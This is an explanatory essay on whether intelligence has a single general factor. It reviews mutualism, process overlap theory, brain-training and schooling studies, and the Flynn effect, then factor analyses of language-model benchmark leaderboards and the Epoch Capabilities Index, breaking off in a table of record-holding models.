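$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here x is a person's current level on process i, such as memory or vocabulary, and a sets how fast it grows. K is the level at which the process would stop growing if it got no help, a limit that depends on genes and environment. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that flattens out at K. The second term adds the help from all the other processes, and M is the strength of that help. Growth stops when

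$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

so each process ends up above its own limit, by an amount that depends on how well the others have developed.

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew every limit independently, so that someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for vocabulary. When the processes did not help one another (M = 0), the final levels were uncorrelated. When every M was 0.05, the correlations came out close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data. A third simulation had no mutual help but gave each person correlated limits, as a general ability would, and its results looked almost identical.

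The algebra shows where the correlations come from. With 16 processes and M at 0.05, the final levels work out as

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

The sum in brackets is the same for all of a person's processes, which makes the processes correlate at 0.51. But it is not a general ability. One person may have a high sum because of memory, another because of language, and a third because none of their processes is weak.

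One weakness of the model is that the average interaction, though it can be weak, has to fall within a fairly narrow range of strengths to produce the correlations of about 0.5 that psychologists find in battery after battery. If M is 0.03, the correlation drops to 0.14, and if M is 0.06, it rises to 0.87. When M reaches one fifteenth, the processes push one another up without limit, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". A model with built-in damping might be less sensitive to M. The simple model does tolerate some variation among the interactions, and the average correlation hardly changes even when about a fifth of them are negative.

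The model can also produce group factors. With four groups of four processes that strengthen each other more within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), the simulated scores fit a hierarchy with four broad abilities and a general factor on top. Test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18, as Nancy Bayley found in 1949, but prediction improves greatly during childhood. The model also reproduces the poor prediction from early scores, because a person's final levels in it depend on the limits and not on the starting point.

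Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor is stable from the age of about three. If mutual help between abilities creates the correlations, they should be weak in small children and strengthen with age. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that the premise is wrong. A more direct test follows people over time to see whether the level of one ability predicts the later growth of another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) did this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more on a test of abstract reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A model with these cross-effects fitted better than one with a general ability, and better than one in which reasoning improves knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve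 reasoning. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

This is the best evidence for mutualism so far, but it covers only two abilities. It is also observational, so children who read a lot might gain on both tests for that reason alone.

### Process overlap theory

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) returned to sampling but dropped the assumption that all elements are alike. They distinguish executive processes, such as holding information in mind and resisting distraction, from processes that serve one domain, such as language or spatial thinking. A typical test item requires both. Most tests use executive processes, whatever their content, and reasoning tests use them most heavily. This overlap makes scores on different tests correlate.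 Kovacs and Conway regard the general factor as a summary of these correlations, not their cause.

The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In Thomson's model the score is a sum, so a person can make up for a weak element with a strong one. Kovacs and Conway multiply the executive and domain sides, so a person has to succeed on both to solve an item. Someone who has lost track of the instructions can't make up for it with excellent spatial skill.

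Suppose a puzzle has an executive part and a spatial part, and a person must get past both to solve it. If someone with weak executive processes gets past the executive part half the time, raising their chance of success on the spatial part from 60 to 90 per cent raises their chance of solving the puzzle from 30 to 45 per cent. For someone who gets past the executive part 95 per cent of the time, the same improvement raises it from 57 to 86 per cent. Specific skills therefore make more difference among people with strong executive processes, so their scores on different kinds of test should correlate less. This would explain why the general factor is weaker in high-scoring groups.

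How much this differs from a general ability is debatable. If a handful of executive processes limit performance on nearly everything, a defender of the cause claim might accept those processes as the cause. Kovacs and Conway would answer that there are several such processes, that their importance varies from test to test, and that no single quantity represents them all. The disagreement matters in practice because strengthening the executive processes should raise scores on a wide range of tests. Trials of working memory training have tried to strengthen them.

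### The case for a single cause

None of these models rules out a general ability, and several findings are easier to understand if there is one.

The positive manifold has very few exceptions. Jensen (1992) wrote that he had yet to find a replicated negative correlation between ability tests, apart from those explained by sampling error or a restricted range of ability. Practice time and brain tissue are limited, so one might expect some abilities to develop at the expense of others. A single ability that contributes to every test would directly explain why exceptions are so rare. Sampling theory has to assume that every pair of tests draws on some of the same underlying processes, and mutualism has to assume that abilities nearly always help each other develop more than they compete.

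Differences in intelligence between people also last. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half the variance in intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80. Genes account for more of the variance in adults than in children, and the effect of growing up in the same home nearly disappears by adulthood. A lasting biological difference that affects all mental work would fit these facts, as would the genetic overlap between cognitive tests. The mutualism model also predicts that heritability rises with age, so that finding doesn't favor either explanation.

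Researchers have proposed several biological explanations for the general factor, including the speed or efficiency of neurons, the size of the brain, and a network that links the parietal and frontal lobes. According to Tredoux, brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, which accounts for 16 per cent of the variance. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation at 0.24. After a century of research, none of these explanations has won general acceptance, which is the most serious problem for the cause claim.

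General ability could be one property even if it has many physical ingredients. An engine's power depends on its cylinders, valves and fuel supply, yet power is a real property of the engine, and acceleration, towing and hill climbing are all limited by it. An engineer can measure an engine's power without timing the car, but psychologists have no such independent measure of general ability.

Supporters also reject the charge that they rely on correlations alone. One of them, a writer called Dalliard, replied to Shalizi that they also cite genetic findings and confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified beforehand, according to a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *g, a statistical myth*. Genetic evidence is useful here because it comes from outside the test scores. Confirmatory analysis is less useful, since the rival models can produce the same correlations.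 Shalizi's *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests, as an idea for future work, that the shape of the cloud of scores might separate the models where correlations cannot.

### What each explanation implies for training

An intervention can distinguish explanations that a table of correlations cannot. Suppose all tests correlate at 0.51 and have equal loadings, and a training programme raises scores on one test by one standard deviation. The gain to expect on each of the others depends on what produces the correlations and on what the training has changed:

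| Explanation | What the training improves | Gain on each other test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Single general ability | The general ability itself | 1.00 |
| Sampling | Every element the trained test uses, all equally | 0.51 |
| Mutualism, 16 processes | The growth limit of one process | 0.17 |

The figures follow from the equations above. Under the sampling model, training on one test improves about half the elements of every other test, so the gain on another test, as a fraction of the gain on the trained one, equals the correlation between them. Under mutualism, raising the limit of one process adds six times as much to that process as to any other, and the others take time to benefit. If a programme raises the current level of a process without changing any limit, the gain fades, because the final levels don't depend on the starting point.

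So the same correlation of 0.51 is compatible with complete transfer, half transfer or very little, and with none at all if practice improves only what is specific to the trained test, such as familiarity with its format. A correlation across people compares people who differ in their genes, homes, schooling and everything they have learned since birth, whereas a training study changes one thing in each person for a few weeks.

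A failure of transfer is therefore evidence against the transfer claim, but it cannot refute the cause claim, because the training may have left a general ability unchanged.

### Trials of brain training

*Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), by Adrian Owen and colleagues, reports the largest early test. Owen's team recruited viewers of a BBC science programme and randomly assigned them to three groups for six weeks of online training, which 11,430 adults aged 18 to 60 completed. The first group practised reasoning, planning and problem solving. The second practised memory, attention, visual skills and arithmetic, using tasks like those in commercial brain-training products. The control group looked up answers to obscure general-knowledge questions. All were asked to train for at least ten minutes a day, three days a week. Before and after the six weeks, everyone took four tests of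 reasoning and memory that were not part of the training.

People improved at the tasks they practised, but these gains did not carry over to the four tests, even where a test closely resembled the training. The second group could remember 0.03 more digits after training, while the control group, which had done no memory training, improved by 0.2 digits. Owen and colleagues calculated that at the second group's rate, a person would have to train for almost four years to remember one extra digit.

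The average participant completed only about 25 sessions, or a little over four hours if each lasted ten minutes. A longer or harder programme might do more. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that practising the n-back, a demanding working memory task, improved fluid reasoning after only a few weeks. In the n-back, a person must notice when an item matches the one several places earlier in a sequence. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain in fluid reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or between three and four IQ points.

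Training studies can overstate the benefit of training when the control group does nothing, because people who have just completed a course may try harder on the second test or expect to do better. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues (2019), combined the results of earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, chess, music and video games. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), but its effect on reasoning, language and speed (far transfer) was small at best. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the researchers found that the average far transfer was zero. It also did not differ by age group or type of training, which makes it harder to argue that the average conceals some programmes that work.

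Another meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2020), combined 41 studies with 2,375 children. The children gained more on memory tasks that more closely resembled the training, and gained almost nothing in intelligence, mathematics or language.

Across people, working memory is one of the best predictors of the general factor. Shalizi, who thinks the general factor is a myth, names working memory as the one thing from cognitive psychology that correlates with it. Yet weeks of practice on working memory tasks improve reasoning little or not at all. People probably learn tricks, such as grouping digits into familiar dates, that don't help with reasoning puzzles. If so, the training never enlarged working memory, and process overlap theory avoids refutation in the same way as the theory of a general ability. Supporters of either theory would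 greatly strengthen their case by finding a programme that enlarges working memory.

### Schooling and the Flynn effect

School provides far more training, and the results are positive. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. Bright children tend to stay at school longer, so the analysis included only three kinds of study that could separate the effect of schooling from this selection.

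Studies that measured intelligence before and after people received different amounts of schooling estimated a gain of 1.2 IQ points for each extra year. Studies of cases where a government made everyone stay at school longer estimated 2.1 points. A third group of studies compared children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, and estimated 5.2 points. These children took their tests while still at school, so part of the larger figure may reflect recent lessons. The average across all the studies was 3.4 points per year.

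An IQ score combines results from many tests, so it can rise because a general ability has improved or because several separate skills have. If schooling works through a general ability, scores should rise twice as much on a test with a loading of 0.8 on the general factor as on one with a loading of 0.4. If it teaches separate skills, the gains can follow any pattern.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) examined this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They had data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. They controlled for the score at 11 and compared models in which education affected the general factor, individual tests or both. In the best-fitting model, education affected particular tests directly, with no effect through the general factor.

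The amount of schooling the Scots received was not random, but in a Swedish study it nearly was. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Magnus Carlsson and colleagues, 2015) relied on the army's testing of 18-year-old men on nearly random dates, which meant that some had spent more days at school before the test than others. Ten extra school days raised scores on tests of synonyms and technical comprehension by about one per cent of a standard deviation, but did not raise scores on spatial and logical tests. The gains still add up over twelve years of schooling, and an employer may not care whether schooling improves one ability or twenty skills. But the distinction is essential to the transfer claim. Gains across many tests come from years of teaching in many subjects, and teaching only Latin would not produce them.

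The longest record of change is the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined data on almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. Full IQ scores rose by 2.8 points per decade. Scores on tests of fluid reasoning rose by 4.1 points and scores on tests of acquired knowledge by only 2.1, even though vocabulary tests, which measure acquired knowledge, have some of the highest loadings on the general factor. *Is the Flynn Effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) found a correlation of −0.38 between a test's loading and its gain. If a rise in general ability had driven the gains, this correlation should have been positive.

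Defenders of a general ability take this to mean that the Flynn effect is not a rise in general ability. This position is consistent, but it implies that average scores can rise by 28 points in a century while the ability they are supposed to measure stays roughly the same. The same score therefore need not indicate the same ability in 1920 and 2000. The other theories can explain the rise more easily, because if many partly separate skills underlie test performance, schooling, smaller families and more abstract work could each have improved some of them.

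More recent changes support the same conclusion. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose and later fell even between brothers, so changes in which families have children cannot be the main explanation. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed online tests taken by 394,378 adults between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on verbal reasoning, abstract patterns and series of letters and numbers, but from 2011 on they rose on tests of mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. The volunteers who take an online test may differ from year to year, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

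## The general factor across thousands of open language models

Factor analysis needs only a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. Public leaderboards provide such tables for language models, and since 2023 several researchers have searched them for a general factor. Models can answer thousands of questions per test without tiring. Developers also often publish their models' parameter counts, so researchers can check how strongly the general factor correlates with model size.

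### From 29 models to 591

An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors instead of one in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, and the average was 0.56. A comprehension factor, which covered tasks such as summarising news articles, accounted for 33 per cent of the variance. A factor for plain text prediction accounted for 31 per cent, and one for reasoning, including mathematics, for 17 per cent.

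Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. But their three factors were correlated: comprehension with reasoning at 0.51, comprehension with text prediction at 0.43, and reasoning with text prediction at 0.22. A higher-level general factor could explain these correlations, as with Thurstone's abilities, and comprehension would load almost 1 on it. The study included too few models to settle the matter, especially as several were different sizes of the same model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum.

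Models with instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict text worse (−0.50), a pattern that is hard to capture in any single score.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many entries were hardly independent, because anyone can take a published model, train it a little further or merge it with another, and submit the result under a new name. Fifty near-copies of one strong model and fifty of one weak model would produce almost perfect correlations between all tests.

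A clustering program removed the most redundant entries, which left 2,680. Three months later, another 264 were no longer on the site, and one was a duplicate name, so 2,415 remained. For a stricter sample, Ilić and Gignac used names, sizes and version numbers to pick out distinct models, and kept 1,599. For the strictest, they treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and at most about 20 single-character changes would turn one name into the other. That left 591. All three samples gave very similar results. However, models descended from the same parent can have unrelated names, so the number of independent cases is probably well below 591.

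The twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, everyday reasoning, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A statistical model with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted the data, while the model Ilić and Gignac had expected to fit, with four broad abilities taken from human psychology, did not. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. The effective dimensionality calculated from their table of correlations is 1.7, about half the 3.5 of the ten-test battery in which every pair correlated at 0.45.

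They also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This statistic is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor:

$$\omega_h = \frac{(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{12})^2}{\text{variance of the total score}}$$

Each a is a test's loading on the general factor. The loadings average 0.81, so the numerator is (12 × 0.81)², or 94.5. If every test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 12 + 132 × 0.73, or 108.4. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.87, so the reported 0.94 looks too high unless it comes from another version of the formula. Human test batteries typically reach the mid to high 0.80s, so at 0.87 models would be no different from humans.

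Part of the gap between the models' correlation of 0.73 and the human average of 0.45 to 0.50 comes from measurement error. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac put the subtests of a standard human battery at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting a human correlation of 0.475 for that lower reliability raises it to about 0.61, which closes roughly half the gap. The models' tests were also more alike, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

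The general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54. Scores climbed steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Ilić and Gignac call this diminishing returns and note that a larger model also needs more training text to benefit from its size. This pattern doesn't contradict Altman's logarithm, which implies that going from 1 to 10 billion parameters should bring the same gain as going from 8 to 80 billion.

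Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac had earlier defined intelligence by performance on new tasks. By that definition, solving a puzzle shows intelligence if the kind of puzzle is unfamiliar, and achievement if the person has practised it for years. A language model's training text may contain a test's subject matter, similar questions, or the questions themselves. A positive manifold would appear whether the scores reflected intelligence or achievement.

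### Predicting new tasks from a few components

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used benchmark scores to predict performance on new tasks, the test that the summary claim has to pass. The paper analysed 77 base models (models not yet instruction-tuned) from 21 families. Each family is a series of models of different sizes built to the same recipe, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component of the benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

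Two equations connect these components to training compute and to new tasks:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

S is model m's position on the components, and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν are specific to model family f and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. E is the model's error rate on a new task, β gives the weight of each component for that task, and α is a constant. The logarithm on the left of the second equation keeps predicted error rates between 0 and 1.

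Suppose there is one component, and S equals log₁₀ C − 22 in one family and log₁₀ C − 21.5 in another. The second family then reaches any given level of S with about a third of the compute. But the second equation includes neither compute nor family, so two models with the same S should do equally well on the new task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which require a series of actions. Using models weaker than the smallest Llama 2, they also predicted performance on some tasks that larger models had seemed to master suddenly. These results support summarizing a model's abilities with a few numbers, but give less support for using only one, since programming ability turned out to matter most for the agent tasks.

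### The objection that the factor is model size

Within each family, the logarithm of training compute accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the first component. Perhaps the component is just an indirect measure of model size. Spearman adjusted his schoolboys' results for age to avoid a similar problem, since a group of children aged 6 to 16 would show a very large general factor that mostly reflected their ages.

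Kearns (2025) makes this objection to all three studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had evaluated 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. For 4,395 of them, he had complete results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set chosen because no model at the time outperformed the average human rater on it. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors jointly explained. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor.

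Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It first transforms the scores, because a model can't score above 100 per cent and can get some answers right by guessing. Apart from constants, the transformed score is

$$B' = \ln\frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

where B is the proportion of correct answers and c the proportion expected from guessing. On a task with two options, 75 per cent correct becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 2.2. The model then lets each ability depend on size:

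$$\text{ability}_k = w_k \log n + \text{remainder}$$

Here n is the number of parameters and w the strength of the dependence. Each transformed score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus error. Kearns also fitted models with only one of the two changes, and for three of the four he reports how the variance divides among the largest factors. RMSEA is a measure of misfit, so lower is better:

| Scores | Size included | Shares of the largest factors, per cent | RMSEA |
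|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72, 16 | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41, 37, 14 | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41, 36, 14 | 0.068 |

The table doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for model size. Transforming the scores breaks up that factor, and adding size afterwards changes almost nothing. How evenly the variance is divided among factors also depends partly on rotation, which leaves the correlations unchanged. Kearns's three large factors all still correlate with size, so they probably correlate with one another too, and a general factor could explain that.

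He checked this more directly in a preliminary analysis by removing the part of each score that size predicts. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for about a quarter of the original correlation. Psychologists find about the same remaining correlation between human tests, and the first principal component would still account for at least half the variance.

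Leaving size out reproduces the correlations slightly better (see the RMSEA column), but including it gives clearly better results on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. Size does carry information about the scores, but these results don't establish whether a general factor remains once size is accounted for.

Kearns also tested how well his model predicts scores on held-out tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated the language models' abilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those abilities and the held-out task on the lowest 80 per cent of scores, and predicted the top 20 per cent. His model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal components of Ruan and colleagues. It was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant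 (p = 0.64), and a single task produced about 70 per cent of it. Size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56, which suggests that the components measure more than size.

### Six benchmarks and a correlation that changes sign

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's six main scores for all 4,576 models. The benchmarks were BBH, IFEval (following instructions), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects). The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, compared with 3.0 for six tests that all correlate at 0.45. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96, so they rank models almost identically. IFEval added the most independent information.

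Even with so few dimensions, the choice of weights affects which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six scores, the top model changed in 38 per cent of them. The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH. A single score can roughly rank a large population of models and still be a poor way to choose between two good ones.

The number of dimensions depends on the tests and can't be predicted from their labels. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and models' scores on them correlate at 0.95 on average. Unlike human experts, then, language models barely specialize by subject. BigCodeBench contains only programming tasks, yet its effective dimensionality is 29. Much of that is noise, since only about eight of its components exceed what chance would produce and only the first two or so reappear when different models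 are tested. That is still more than Sha and Zhao found in most of the other 21 benchmarks they examined.

The result also depends on which models are included. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and analysed 500 models at a time. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The rise resembles Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and Sha and Zhao think it reflects the different training philosophies behind the best models. But the models in each group had similar overall scores, which by itself weakens correlations, as it does among people.

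The choice of models most strikingly affects the correlation between MATH and MuSR, which is 0.50 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188. In that subset, models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at reasoning about stories.

Sha and Zhao present this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose one small model scores 10 and 30 on two tests and another scores 20 on both, while one large model scores 60 and 80 and another scores 70 on both. At each size, the model that is better on one test is worse on the other, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.92 because size raises both scores. Most of the 188 models were large, with at least 161 having 14 billion parameters or more, so size could do less to raise both scores together.

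But size can't be the whole explanation. Controlling for size leaves the correlation within the subset almost unchanged, at −0.63. Among the 3,502 models on the full leaderboard with known sizes, the correlation is still positive after controlling for size, at 0.32. It would be negative if models of a given size generally had to do worse on one test to do better on the other. The correlation was also positive in all seven subpopulations that Sha and Zhao took from the full leaderboard, some of them defined by size.

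The way the subset came about matters more. It consists of the models with public scores on every subtask, and it over-represents well-known ones. Selection of this kind can reverse a correlation. For two scores with equal variance,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of their sum} - \text{variance of their difference}}{\text{variance of their sum} + \text{variance of their difference}}$$

If each score has a variance of 1 and ρ is 0.50, the sum of the two scores has a variance of 3 and the difference a variance of 1. Suppose that well-known models are all fairly good overall, so that among them the variance of the sum shrinks to 0.22 while that of the difference stays at 1. The correlation is then (0.22 − 1)/(0.22 + 1), or −0.64. The standard deviation of overall scores would have to fall by almost three quarters to produce this, so selection on overall quality is probably not the only cause.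 Sha and Zhao also suggest differences in training style. They advise expecting opposite results on the two tests when choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, but a sample of 188 unrepresentative models is not enough to support that advice.

For those 188 models, however, no single score can represent both tests well. Suppose a score correlates at r with each test. Its correlation with the sum of the two standardised tests is then 2r divided by the standard deviation of the sum, √(2 + 2ρ). A correlation cannot exceed 1, so

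$$r \leq \frac{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

When ρ is −0.64, the limit is √(0.36/2), or 0.42, and the equally weighted average of the two tests reaches it. Any score that correlates more strongly with one test must correlate less strongly with the other. Across the whole leaderboard, ρ is 0.50 and the limit is 0.87, so a single score can summarize the two tests well there, but only poorly in the population where ρ is −0.64.

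### Size as a cause instead of a nuisance

The objection about size rests on the assumption that researchers should remove the influence of size before they look for a general factor. If psychologists found that a property of the brain explained most of the human general factor, most would say they had found its cause rather than call the factor an illusion. Burnell and colleagues compare model size with brain size, and Ilić and Gignac compare it with the density of neurons. Parameter count correlates with the models' general factor at 0.54, which is higher than the estimates of 0.24 and 0.4 for brain size and intelligence. Kearns himself describes size as an upstream cause of capabilities.

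Whether to adjust for size depends on the question. Spearman adjusted for age because he wanted to know whether boys of the same age differed in a general way. A company that can only run models of 7 billion parameters likewise needs to know how models of that size differ, and has to expect weaker correlations. Someone who wants to predict a model's performance on a new task has no reason to remove the differences that come from size. So the effect of size doesn't undermine the summary claim, as long as the score keeps predicting well.

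Model size is a better candidate for the cause of a general factor than anything psychologists have found in the brain. Researchers can count parameters without giving a model any test, and developers can change the number. Comparisons within model families come close to an experiment because the training recipe stays much the same while the scale changes. The first component rises with compute in every family for which Ruan and colleagues had comparable data. But size leaves about half the variance in Kearns's dominant factor unexplained, and models of equal size can differ greatly in the quantity and quality of their training text.

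A larger model might have more of one general ability, or it might have room for more separate skills, as in Thomson's sampling model. Either would make large models better than small ones on nearly every test. In the second case, size would be a common cause of the scores even though the model had no general ability.

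## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the case for ranking frontier models by one number

Every model on the Hugging Face leaderboard was scored on the same tests, so researchers could correlate the scores directly. The leading commercial models have no such common record. Their developers choose which benchmarks to report and rarely say how many parameters a model has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have few or no useful tests in common.

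### One number per model and two per benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m gets a single ability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, turns these into a predicted score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

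A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope controls how fast the score rises with ability around that point. Psychologists use almost the same formula in item response theory to estimate people's abilities from their answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often not public.

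They estimate an ability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about ambiguous sentences, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by definition. Suppose a second, invented benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The formula then predicts these scores:

| | Ability | WinoGrande | Invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
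| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same difference in ability is worth 10 percentage points on the easy test and 62 on the hard one. Now suppose that GPT-4 had taken only WinoGrande and GPT-5 only the invented benchmark. The raw scores of 83 and 65 per cent would put GPT-4 ahead. Solving the formula for ability corrects this:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

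GPT-4 gets 0 + 1.60 = 1.60, and GPT-5 gets 2.5 + 0.15 = 2.65. The comparison works only if other models took both tests, because we need their scores to calculate how much harder the second test is.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three scores or fewer and used a program to estimate all 253 abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for the values that best fit the actual scores. They gave the program no release dates or training compute, yet the estimated ability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

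### What a point on the index means

Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. On the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the June 2024 version, one unit in Ho and colleagues' calculation equals about 24 points on the index. Because the zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, a model at 150 does not have 15 per cent more intelligence than one at 130.

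Differences between index values are meaningful. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, has an index value of 138.8 and scores 8 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142.0 and scores 19 per cent, so a difference of 3.2 points corresponds to a 2.7-fold increase in the odds of success. GPT-5 mini scores 78 per cent on easier competition problems, so the number of percentage points that an index point adds depends on the test.

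This partly answers Michell's complaint that people attach numbers to intelligence without showing that it is a quantity. One set of ability estimates has to fit 38 curves at once, which limits how far anyone could stretch or squeeze the scale. But the equal spacing comes from assuming that the curves are logistic. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that level off abruptly at 0 and 100 per cent, and these predicted the scores just as well. With straight lines, equal gains in ability add equal percentage points to a benchmark score instead of multiplying the odds of success by equal factors. The two versions nearly agree in the middle of a benchmark's range but differ near its floor and ceiling. The data therefore support more than a ranking, but they do not determine how large a step is for a model near the limits of the available tests.

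Gains on the index are easier to interpret when converted into task length. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Time has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense in a way that "twice as intelligent" does not. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the conversion may not hold for other kinds of work.

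### The record and the near ties behind it

Epoch AI gives each record holder a 90 per cent confidence interval:

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

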